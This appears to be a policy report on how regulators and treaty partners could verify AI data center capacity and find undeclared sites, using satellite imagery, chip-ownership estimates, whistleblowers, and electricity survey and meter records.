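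Outside estimates can also be wrong about when a site reaches a given capacity. The researchers thought Abilene had reached 600 MW at the start of April 2026, until a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was operating on April 22. Their estimate for the site later jumped from 421 MW to 824 MW within a few days, partly because of a revision and partly because of new progress. With such evidence, a rule that applies from the day a site exceeds a threshold would be hard to enforce, even if everyone agreed on the site's final size.

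Forecasts are even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site would be fully operational by September 2027, but Epoch AI now expects this in the second quarter of 2028. Outsiders can therefore check a threshold for existing capacity much more reliably than one for planned capacity.

Epoch AI has applied the method to a growing share of the world's AI computing. Its database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 percent of the total, and by December 3, 2026, the estimated share had risen to 46 percent. The interval around that estimate is wide, 30 to 79 percent, because the share depends on two uncertain totals, the capacity at the tracked sites and the capacity of all the AI chips sold. Epoch AI also deliberately leaves out some sites, concentrating on data centers that opened in 2024 or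 later. In the United States, it generally includes only those expected to reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete.

### Images against announcements and permits

The Federation of American Scientists studied two sites to test how far satellite images can verify what companies say and do. The study's author had also contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the study uses much the same approach and isn't an independent test of it.

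The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna, a data center company, announced that it had broken ground there on a 100 MW facility with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground at the site, so the claim about breaking ground was accurate.

Khazna said in a press release on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations and bare ground across large parts of the eastern side. The steel framing was only nearing completion in August, when some of the eastern side was still exposed. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it is hard to think of a meaning that would fit the images.

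Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the first phase. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the first date was unrealistic. A regulator who relied on that date would have expected a working 100 MW data center more than a year too early. The images corrected the schedule but did not verify the 100 MW, which remained the company's own figure.

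According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After the public complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. The people who discovered the extra turbines had chartered the flight to look for them, so they already suspected something. The study argues that a satellite image could have shown the same thing.

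Colossus also shows how much a local utility's information can help. The utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW for a small one and 150 MW for a planned larger one. A third looked about the same size as the larger one, so an analyst could infer a total of about 300 MW. The utility later confirmed that xAI had requested this much. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, which includes the right answer but is too wide for a regulator to judge whether the site meets a 300 MW threshold.

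Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from them. The study accepts that images can't show chips but treats them as good evidence of construction and rough capacity. Most of its findings support the claim about construction. Progress at Ajman and turbines at Colossus were easy to see, but the capacity estimate for Colossus spanned a factor of 2.5. Earlier images might help in estimating the number of chips, since a photograph of unfinished foundations can sometimes show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

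### Whether the machines are running

The estimates above are of a site's capacity, which can exceed its actual use. Sites in Epoch AI's database typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, and a finished building may hold no chips for some months.

Ordinary images can give a few clues about whether a building is running and how heavily. At Council Bluffs, Epoch AI saw water vapor rising from five of the seven cooling towers at each of two buildings and concluded that the buildings were running close to full capacity. Moving fans leave colored smears in some satellite images because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used these smears, along with parked cars, to decide when buildings at a Chinese site had opened. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* used drone footage of spinning fans to determine this for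 one building.

Thermal images measure heat more directly. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, describes a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu, the British company that took it, says that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are running and which are dormant. Repeated images could show when each building starts up, even at night, when ordinary cameras capture little.

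These are the vendor's own claims, and the report doesn't compare them with the mine's electricity records. SatVu describes the image as showing activity, not as measuring how many megawatts the site was using. A weak heat signature could mean that a site is small, idle or only partly full, so an image taken on a quiet day would be little help in judging whether the site meets a capacity threshold. Thermal imaging would be more useful for catching an operator who falsely claims that a building is empty or still under construction.

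An outside estimate also can't distinguish AI from other computing. The hot chillers and transformers at the Rockdale site look like those of an AI data center of the same size. The intensity of the cooling is sometimes a clue. At Horinger, the researchers concluded that two of the three zones had enough cooling for AI work and the third did not. But cooling intensity would not distinguish AI chips from cryptocurrency mining machines, which also produce a lot of heat in a small space.

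Epoch AI also had to allow for unused space at Horinger, which satellite images could not have shown. Huawei's next building there can reportedly support 100,000 AI chips, but a report on the area says that only about 76 percent of its racks are occupied, so Epoch AI assumes 76,000.

### Sites near a threshold

An estimation error that hardly matters for the largest sites can decide whether a smaller one is judged to fall under a rule. Colossus 2 would exceed a 100 MW threshold even if its true capacity were a quarter of the estimate. But if estimates can be off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a site estimated at between about 14 and 28 MW could be on either side of the 20 MW threshold in the American grid-cost law.

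If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's 80 percent figure implies the following chances:

| Estimated size | Chance that the site really exceeds 20 MW |
|---|---|
| 10 MW | Under 1% |
| 14 MW | 9% |
| 17 MW | 27% |
| 20 MW | 50% |
| 24 MW | 76% |
| 28 MW | 90% |
| 35 MW | 98% |

The true chances near the threshold are probably lower, because small data centers are more common than large ones. An estimate of 24 MW is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

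The accuracy assumed in the table is also optimistic. The researchers mostly track sites that will reach around 100 MW, and their method may be less accurate at 20 MW, where a building may have less distinctive equipment or share it with a neighbor. The factor of 1.4 also applies to IT power, while the American threshold applies to the whole site's demand, so uncertainty about the peak PUE widens the error. A site with 16 MW of IT power would need 19.2 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2, but 22.4 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4.

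An operator could exploit the uncertainty in outside estimates by declaring less capacity than it has. If it builds a 25 MW site and declares 19 MW, an outside estimate of 25 MW won't prove that the declaration is false. Under-declaring can hide more capacity when the threshold is higher. An operator with 139 MW could declare 99 MW to stay under a 100 MW limit, and the 40 MW difference is enough to power about 23,000 H100s.

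How accurate the estimate needs to be depends on how the regulator uses it. If the regulator is only sending a questionnaire, it can send one to every site estimated at more than 14 MW. This would reach about nine in ten of the sites just over the threshold and a higher share of larger ones, but also some sites below the threshold. Fining an operator for failing to register is more serious, so the regulator would want an estimate well above 28 MW or other evidence, such as the operator's electricity bills.

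A threshold in operations per second has a much wider band of uncertainty because the regulator also has to guess which chips the site uses. The old American cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second is about 50,500 H100-equivalents. A site would need about 118 MW of IT power to reach it with the mix of chips at Papillion, but only 35 MW with the mix at Council Bluffs. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 at each end widens the range to 25–166 MW. Someone who knew only that Google owned the chips could not confidently say whether a site within that range exceeded the threshold.

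Knowing when the building opened would narrow the range considerably, since Google is unlikely to fill a new building with chips from several years ago. But owners can replace the chips in an old building, and the change may not be visible from outside if the power and cooling stay the same.

Huawei's site in Wuhu illustrates the problem, even though the American rule would not have applied to it. The earlier estimate of its capacity was 97,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice the threshold. The revised estimate is only 5 percent above the threshold, and an error of a factor of 1.4 in the power estimate alone would put the capacity anywhere from 38,000 to 74,000. However, the site's estimated IT power of 197 MW is clearly above all the power thresholds that American legislators have proposed.

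### Who uses the chips, and for what

Outside measurement can't show who is using a data center. Colossus 2 looked the same after Anthropic became a customer, and the database names Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI as the site's users because the companies announced their agreements. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha, Council Bluffs and Papillion sites, but marks each listing as speculative.

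Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate attempt to estimate how much computing five leading AI developers use or rent. It gives a range for each developer's total. These ranges could help a regulator decide which companies to question, but they don't show which buildings each company is using.

The purpose of a site's computing is even harder to determine. As Epoch AI points out, a data center can run many jobs at once, or its owner can divide it among several customers. A 200 MW site's cooling towers would look much the same whether it was training one very large model, training dozens of small ones or answering questions from millions of users.

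## Finding data centers that nobody has declared

All these ways of measuring a data center from outside require knowing where it is. A regulator can enforce a capacity threshold on undeclared sites only if it can locate them. Researchers have studied two main ways to find them. One is to search satellite images for buildings that look like data centers, which works only above a minimum size called the detection floor. The other is to count the AI chips that manufacturers have sold and work out how many are unaccounted for.

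### A classifier for satellite images

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that size. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and Clymer described the smallest as a small university cluster.

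This is weak evidence for a limit at 10 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. A 3.2 MW site can power about 2,000 H100s, and a 10 MW site 6,000 or 7,000. Four misses also don't prove that the classifier always fails on small sites. If it recognized half of them, it would still miss all four one time in 16.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites behind it. If there were ten, a classifier that recognizes only 74 percent of such sites would have a one-in-20 chance of finding them all. If there were 100, a classifier that recognizes 97 percent would have the same chance. Any such test also has to use known data centers, which may be easier to recognize than the ones a regulator is searching for.

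Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistook ordinary buildings for data centers either, and the cost of searching a whole country depends on that rate. Suppose a country has a million buildings of plausible size, ten of which are undeclared AI data centers. A classifier that finds all ten but wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000 would produce about 1,010 candidates, 99 percent of them ordinary buildings. Buying a recent high-resolution image of each candidate would cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars, which a government could afford. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 20, it would produce about 50,000 candidates, and the images would cost about 50 times as much.

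### What the cooling equipment reveals

The main argument for a floor near 10 MW is based on cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment that AI data centers of three sizes need with the equipment that a 2018 government survey found on American commercial buildings. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Heat to remove | Typical cooling equipment | Similar equipment on US commercial buildings |
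|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m² and 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

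Large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have tall arrays of them on the ground, next to a building of only about 2,000 square meters. The arrays would look out of place, because most ordinary buildings that small have no cooling tower, and some of those that do have compact rooftop models.

Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data center use air-cooled chillers instead, which are long horizontal boxes on the roof or beside the building. One megawatt of heat is about 284 refrigeration tons, and each chiller can handle a few hundred, so one or two may be enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices have the same equipment. The cooling for 100 H100-equivalents looks like ordinary commercial air conditioning.

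The survey supports the lower end of this argument better than the upper end. About 3 percent of smaller buildings have a cooling tower and about 3 percent of all buildings have central chillers, so by these figures alone, a small building with a tower is no rarer than a building with a chiller. The size of its towers would distinguish the larger site, but Koopmanschap and Barten have no figure for how many small buildings have large arrays of towers.

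Some large sites don't use cooling towers. Colossus 2 has air-cooled chillers, and at its ratio of 121 chillers to about 200 MW, a 10 MW site would need only about six. That would still be a lot for a small building, but six chillers are less conspicuous than an array of towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside. A search based on cooling could therefore miss some sites well above 10 MW, even when their owners aren't trying to hide anything.

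Other methods are of limited help. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures from better angles, but only of the outside of the building, and a state can refuse access to its airspace. Signals intelligence can collect little because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a country. Electricity records can narrow the search, though many other customers draw a steady 10 MW.

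Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The ratings of satellite and aerial surveillance in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft are consistent with this, but they are also judgments rather than measurements.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities.

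If the detection floor is about 10 MW, a regulator has a fair chance of finding an undeclared site above any of the American power thresholds, which range from 20 to 100 MW. The EU's 500 kW threshold and the UK's 1 MW threshold for shared sites are well below the floor, so those rules depend much more on honest declarations. The treaty thresholds that trigger monitoring or licensing are lower still, and the 16-chip threshold is less than 1/600 of the floor.

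### More computing under the same floor

Koopmanschap and Barten express the floor in H100-equivalents, but the cooling equipment a site needs depends on how much heat it produces. A 10 MW site has to remove 10 MW of heat whichever chips it contains. The floor is therefore roughly fixed in megawatts, and the amount of computing that fits below it grows as chips become more efficient.

The next table shows how much computing a site with 10 MW of IT power would have at the ratios of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for existing sites and projects for Omaha. The last column assumes the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

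| Efficiency of the chips | H100-equivalents at 10 MW | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 6,900 | 212 days |
| New Carlisle | 7,900 | 185 days |
| Omaha in 2026 | 8,400 | 174 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 12,400 | 118 days |
| Omaha as projected for 2028 | 22,900 | 64 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 is reasonable for the chips in today's large sites. By 2028 it may be too low by a factor of two or more, because the projection for Omaha averages new chips with old ones. If the last building planned there reaches about 5,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a 10 MW site built the same way would hold about 51,000. That is just enough for 10^20 operations per second, the reporting threshold for clusters in Executive Order 14110. An operator could then have a cluster of that size at a site that is barely identifiable in satellite images.

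Better images or better classifiers could lower the floor, but they would have to improve quickly. If chips continue to provide about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, keeping the same amount of computing visible would require lowering the floor from 10 MW to about 2.4 MW within three years, and Clymer's classifier missed a site larger than 2.4 MW.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

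The second approach starts from sales records. Nobody can run more chips than manufacturers have made, so:

Largest possible hidden cluster = AI chips produced − AI chips accounted for

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to an owner, leaving about 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million that belong to smaller known companies or unknown owners. They put the number of unaccounted-for chips at around a million by assuming that researchers could trace most of the 4.5 million too.

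These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It puts China's share at just over 5 percent, which matches the 1.12 million. The number of physical chips is different because a faster chip counts as more H100-equivalents.

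The total is also out of date. The figure of about 20 million comes from Epoch AI's ownership data, which runs through the end of 2025. Before that data came out, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported a total of just over 15 million, though some of the increase may reflect revised estimates. Since the end of 2025, the five largest sites by computing capacity in Epoch AI's database have reached a combined 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of the 20 million. The world's total must now be considerably higher, and the part that is unaccounted for may have grown with it.

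Ordinary organizations probably own much of the computing without a named owner. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies are probably the most important group of owners after the five largest, though it doesn't estimate their share. The other owners include government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research institutions such as the US national laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 MW of active data centers. At the efficiency of H100 servers, that would be about half a million H100-equivalents, or around 15 percent of the 3.36 million. A few dozen inquiries to such companies could shrink the remainder a lot.

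However, the figure of around a million missing H100-equivalents is a rough guess, and the ownership data behind it are too uncertain to confirm it. In those data, Epoch AI's confidence interval for Google's TPUs alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range spans 1.4 million, which is more than the total supposedly missing.

Tracing chips to their owners also relies on estimates rather than on following individual chips by serial number. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It divides that revenue among the customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the data mostly count chips when the manufacturer delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers.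 The chips may not start running for weeks or months, and the data don't record which country they end up in.

### How much the chip count rules out

If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, a hidden cluster can't be larger than that. This limit adds little, because a cluster that large would have about as much computing power as Stargate Abilene, and satellite images would almost certainly reveal a second site like it. To lower the limit to 10,000, researchers would have to account for 99.95 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

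The count also can't show where the missing computing is. A million missing H100-equivalents might be in 100 sites of 10,000 each or 1,000 sites of 1,000 each. Some could be in boxes waiting for a building to open, or in companies that nobody has asked about their chips. The count limits how much hidden computing there can be in total, while satellite images limit how much of it can be in one place. If nobody is deliberately concealing anything, together they suggest that most of the missing computing is spread over many sites near or below the smallest detectable size.

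The calculation also assumes that buyers keep the chips they are recorded as owning. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* reports that American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which allegedly went to China. It also cites Bloomberg's reporting that a Singaporean cloud company seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported. Sales records would show those chips as sold to a known customer, so only comparing the records with the number of chips on site can reveal that some are missing.

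Epoch AI doubts that smuggling has brought China the millions of chips it would need to come close to the big American companies' total. But even tens of thousands of smuggled chips matter for a selection rule, because 50,500 H100s would have reached the American cluster threshold.

An inspector who doesn't trust the owners can subtract only the chips at known sites from the world total. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing, so more than half would remain unaccounted for. Most of that is presumably in legitimate data centers that are too small or too old for the database, but the inspector would have to visit them or obtain other evidence to be sure.

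A government that wanted a tighter limit would need a register of chips rather than estimates from company accounts. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest starting with declarations and having inspectors count the chips, then installing security cameras to check that the declared chips stay in place. Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. After that, the hidden stock couldn't grow, although better algorithms would still make it more useful.

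### When an operator is hiding

A data center can be larger and still escape detection if its operator deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated and very uncertain, so the range is better read as a sign of uncertainty than as a forecast that such sites exist.

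The range is wide enough to affect several thresholds that looked enforceable, and it includes the American cluster threshold of about 50,500 H100s. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 174 to 203 MW of facility power, so a site just above the American threshold could need less than 100 MW, and even a 100 MW threshold might miss it.

Undeclared data centers are a much bigger problem for a treaty than for a domestic rule. A company that hides a large data center from its own government has to deceive local officials, suppliers and a utility, any of whom could report it, whereas a government that breaks a treaty can control many of the records that outsiders would want to see. A domestic regulator can therefore have some confidence that undeclared sites above a 20 MW threshold will be found, while a treaty partner has reason to doubt this even for a much higher threshold.

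### Informants and intelligence agencies

People may reveal a data center that looks ordinary from above. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which depend on the people who work on AI: programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, including human sources and intercepted communications. All three could help find hidden data centers. The paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to these layers.

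Their proposals concern the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which includes sites too small for satellite images to identify reliably. A project that large needs engineers, technicians and suppliers for a long time. If each person who knows about a site has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87 percent with 200 such people and 18 percent with 20. Relying on people to report sites therefore also works less well at small sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, but it depends on how many people know about the site, not on what the building looks like.

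The assumption of independence is generous, because an operator can choose people it trusts, and they may all have the same reasons to stay quiet. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. They are equally unsure about intelligence agencies and about interviews, which fail if people can lie undetected. But Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, citing strong precedent.

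Neither paper measures how often such methods find a hidden data center. Baker and colleagues rely on published literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The case for these methods is that they need no new technology and could start soon. Intelligence agencies can also act without the other side's consent.

But an agency that finds a hidden site may be unable to show other countries how it knows, and third parties can't easily check its claim. Inspections offer a way around this because the agency only needs enough evidence to justify asking for a visit, and the inspectors can then look for AI chips themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the accused government refuses to let them in, the other parties could presume a violation, as they could under nuclear non-proliferation rules.

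## Electricity records and the US survey of cryptocurrency mines

An undeclared computing site still needs electricity, and the supplier usually meters how much it uses. The closest precedent for finding computing sites through their power use is an early 2024 attempt by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Energy Department, to measure how much electricity the country's cryptocurrency mines were using. A mine is a building or a set of containers full of specialized computers that earn new coins by solving mathematical puzzles. These computers draw power in much the same way as AI chips.

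### How the agency counted the mines

EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) counts 137 mines. The agency compiled the list mostly from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and internet searches. It also used mining firms' autumn 2022 letters to members of Congress who had asked about the firms' electricity use.

Electricity records played a small part in identifying the mines. EIA matched several mines to power plants that already report to it. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, output rose sharply from 2021, when miners moved in, and a growing share of it stayed on site. But EIA had already linked mining to these plants through press articles and company reports, and the records only confirmed those links.

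The agency knew much less about some mines than others:

| What EIA knew | Number of mines |
|---|---|
| That the mine existed | 137 |
| Its maximum electricity use | 101 |
| Both its location and its capacity | 52 |

The 101 mines had a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this total to all 137 mines, but EIA had no figure for the other 36. If those were as large on average as the rest, the total would be about 13,900 MW. They were probably smaller, since large mines get more press coverage.

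EIA estimated the mines' share of US electricity consumption in two ways. The first started from a University of Cambridge estimate that Bitcoin mining used between 67 and 240 terawatt-hours (TWh) worldwide in 2023. About 38 percent of Bitcoin mining took place in the United States, which gives 25 to 91 TWh, or 0.6 to 2.3 percent of the country's consumption. The 38 percent figure was two years old by then, and the estimate leaves out other cryptocurrencies.

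The second estimate started from the list of mines. If the 101 mines ran at 80 percent of capacity, they would use about 70 TWh a year, or 1.8 percent of national consumption. EIA based the 80 percent on information from only a few mines. It also notes that 10,275 MW is 2.3 percent of average national demand, but this compares the mines' maximum demand with a national average, so the match with the top of the first estimate's range means little.

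EIA also warned that miners often move to wherever electricity is cheaper, and that some stack their machines in containers to make moving easier. A list of large AI data centers would go out of date more slowly than a list of mines, because the data centers' buildings and cooling systems can't move.

### The emergency survey

To fill these gaps, EIA decided to run a mandatory survey of the companies. According to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024), EIA asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for emergency approval on January 24, 2024. OMB agreed two days later, which let EIA skip the usual public comments. EIA planned to collect data every month from February through July. *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024) puts the number of companies covered at 82. According to Blockworks' *Crypto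 miner ire over EIA survey bubbles over to the courtroom*, EIA wanted details of their electricity consumption and energy suppliers, among other things.

The agency had a strong legal position on paper. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* notes that federal law allows the agency to demand information from any company engaged in "major energy consumption". The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, also gave a practical reason for collecting the data, arguing that without reporting standards, utilities and grid operators lacked the information to plan for the mines.

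On February 22 the mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued, saying that EIA had no lawful authority to collect the data and that revealing proprietary information would harm them irreparably, according to KERA News (2024). The next day a federal court in Texas blocked the survey for 14 days. EIA then suspended it voluntarily, and on March 1, five weeks after OMB's approval, it settled the case by withdrawing the survey, as Fortune (2024) reported. It also agreed to destroy all the data it had received, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*, so it was left with only the list it had started from.

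The parties settled before the court decided whether EIA could compel the answers. In their clearest argument, the plaintiffs' lawyers at the NCLA (2024), a civil liberties group, said EIA hadn't shown that skipping the normal process would prevent public harm. Members of Congress had been calling for mandatory disclosure since at least February 2023, so it is hard to see why EIA couldn't have invited comments first.

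The paperwork was modest, at most 492 forms if all 82 companies filed for six months. Confidentiality was a more serious concern. Electricity is a mine's main operating cost, so details of its supply could be useful to competitors. The plaintiffs also objected to the government having the information at all, so a promise not to publish it would have only partly addressed their complaint. AI companies would probably feel at least as strongly about their chip counts and customers. An AI regulator that used emergency powers to obtain this information could face a similar lawsuit, even if it had clear authority to ask for it.

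The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as something the federal government could do.

### EIA's surveys of data centers

EIA had also struggled to survey data centers. It ran a trial with 50 data center buildings, and its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that reliable statistics would require a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation.

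By December 2025 EIA's new head, Tristan Abbey, was planning to collect data center information, according to an Axios report cited in a letter from Senator Warren's office. In March 2026 EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilots, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. Tech Jack Solutions, citing a Texas newspaper, says the companies had 1,066 data centers in those regions. If each company reported on only one, the pilots would cover less than a fifth of those data centers.

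According to a letter from EIA (2026) to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the questions covered annual electricity consumption, power generated on site, cooling, PUE, servers, and the building's type, age and floor area. To save companies time, EIA gave each site only some of the questions. It asked for answers by May and planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results by late November, so it is unclear how many companies answered.

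On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, enough for about 690 H100s. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026). EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the survey each year, at a cost of $1,158,268. That is about nine hours and $830 per respondent, compared with the 333 hours per company that BIS expected for its model and cluster reports.

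This time EIA is following the normal procedure, with comments open until January 26, 2027. The notice doesn't specify whether answers would be mandatory, although Abbey told Warren in April that EIA planned a mandatory survey. EIA would publish only totals, under a federal law on statistical confidentiality. That law generally restricts the use of individual answers to statistical purposes, so an AI regulator probably couldn't use them to choose sites for inspection. The utility sales reports required by the December 2026 grid-cost law could at least help check the totals.

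### A Texas audit with more leverage

Texas got more answers from developers because in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused grid approvals for large new data centers until the state had audited them. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covered 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW. ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid, sent developers more than 250 questions, including how much of their own power the projects would generate and who owned them, according to TPR's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). An energy researcher at the University of Houston told TPR that developers would find the questions about finances and ownership "very, very intrusive".

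Even so, 95 percent of the projects responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Martinez's *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026) reports that less than a third of companies had answered an earlier state survey about water use. The pause probably explains much of the difference, since a developer waiting for a grid connection has a strong reason to cooperate. A data center that is already connected or never needs a connection has less to lose by ignoring the form.

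ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, but it later asked the projects for permission to publish them. By December 3 only six had agreed. ERCOT thought developers were worried about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. Companies that refuse to tell the public where they are may still tell a regulator they trust to keep the information secret.

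### What a load record can show

A utility's meter readings also show how steady a customer's power use is. One simple measure is the load factor:

Load factor = electricity used ÷ (peak demand × hours in the period)

Suppose a data center and a factory that closes at night each have a peak demand of 10 megawatts. Over a 30-day month, the data center uses 6,500 megawatt-hours and the factory uses 3,000, so their load factors are 90 percent and 42 percent. With hourly readings, the utility could also see that the data center's demand hardly falls at night.

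Other customers also draw steady power, and Koopmanschap and Barten show that these customers are more numerous at smaller sizes. The data center counts below come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| Steady load | Data centers worldwide above this size | Other customers with similar loads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, chemical plants |
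| 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Cold stores, telephone exchanges, hotels, large supermarkets |
| 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Many ordinary businesses |

A utility can rule out many of these customers, such as established smelters, because it knows their names and addresses. At 10 MW, one utility's territory has few enough candidates to check individually, but at 100 kW, the power draw of a site with fewer than 100 H100s, the United States has millions of mid-size businesses to check.

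Mines are harder to rule out, but their response to electricity prices may identify them. EIA notes that miners often cut their power use when electricity is expensive or when a grid operator pays them to. AI companies have less reason to do this because their chips cost much more than the power they use. An H100 bought for $31,000 and used for four years costs about 90 cents an hour. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its share of the site's electricity costs about 17 cents an hour. Switching it off therefore wastes more than it saves unless electricity prices rise more than fivefold. An AI company could still imitate a mine for a few hours at a time to avoid attention.

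Distinguishing AI training from other computing would require much more frequent measurements of power use. During a large training run, thousands of chips switch largely in unison between calculating and exchanging results, so a site's power draw can rise and fall within seconds. It can also drop suddenly when the run stops. The power draw of a site that answers users' questions would be more likely to follow those users' daily habits.

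Ordinary meter readings would hide the fastest of these swings. If a site repeatedly alternated between drawing 100 MW for eight seconds and 50 MW for two, a meter that recorded 15-minute averages would show a constant 90 MW. A utility could install faster instruments at the substation, but the operator could smooth the load with batteries, and running several jobs at once would also blur the pattern. Billing records can therefore help identify a large computing facility, but they can't reliably show that it is training a model.

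### Getting the records

A domestic regulator can order utilities to hand over their records, but a treaty partner would depend on the cooperation of foreign utilities.

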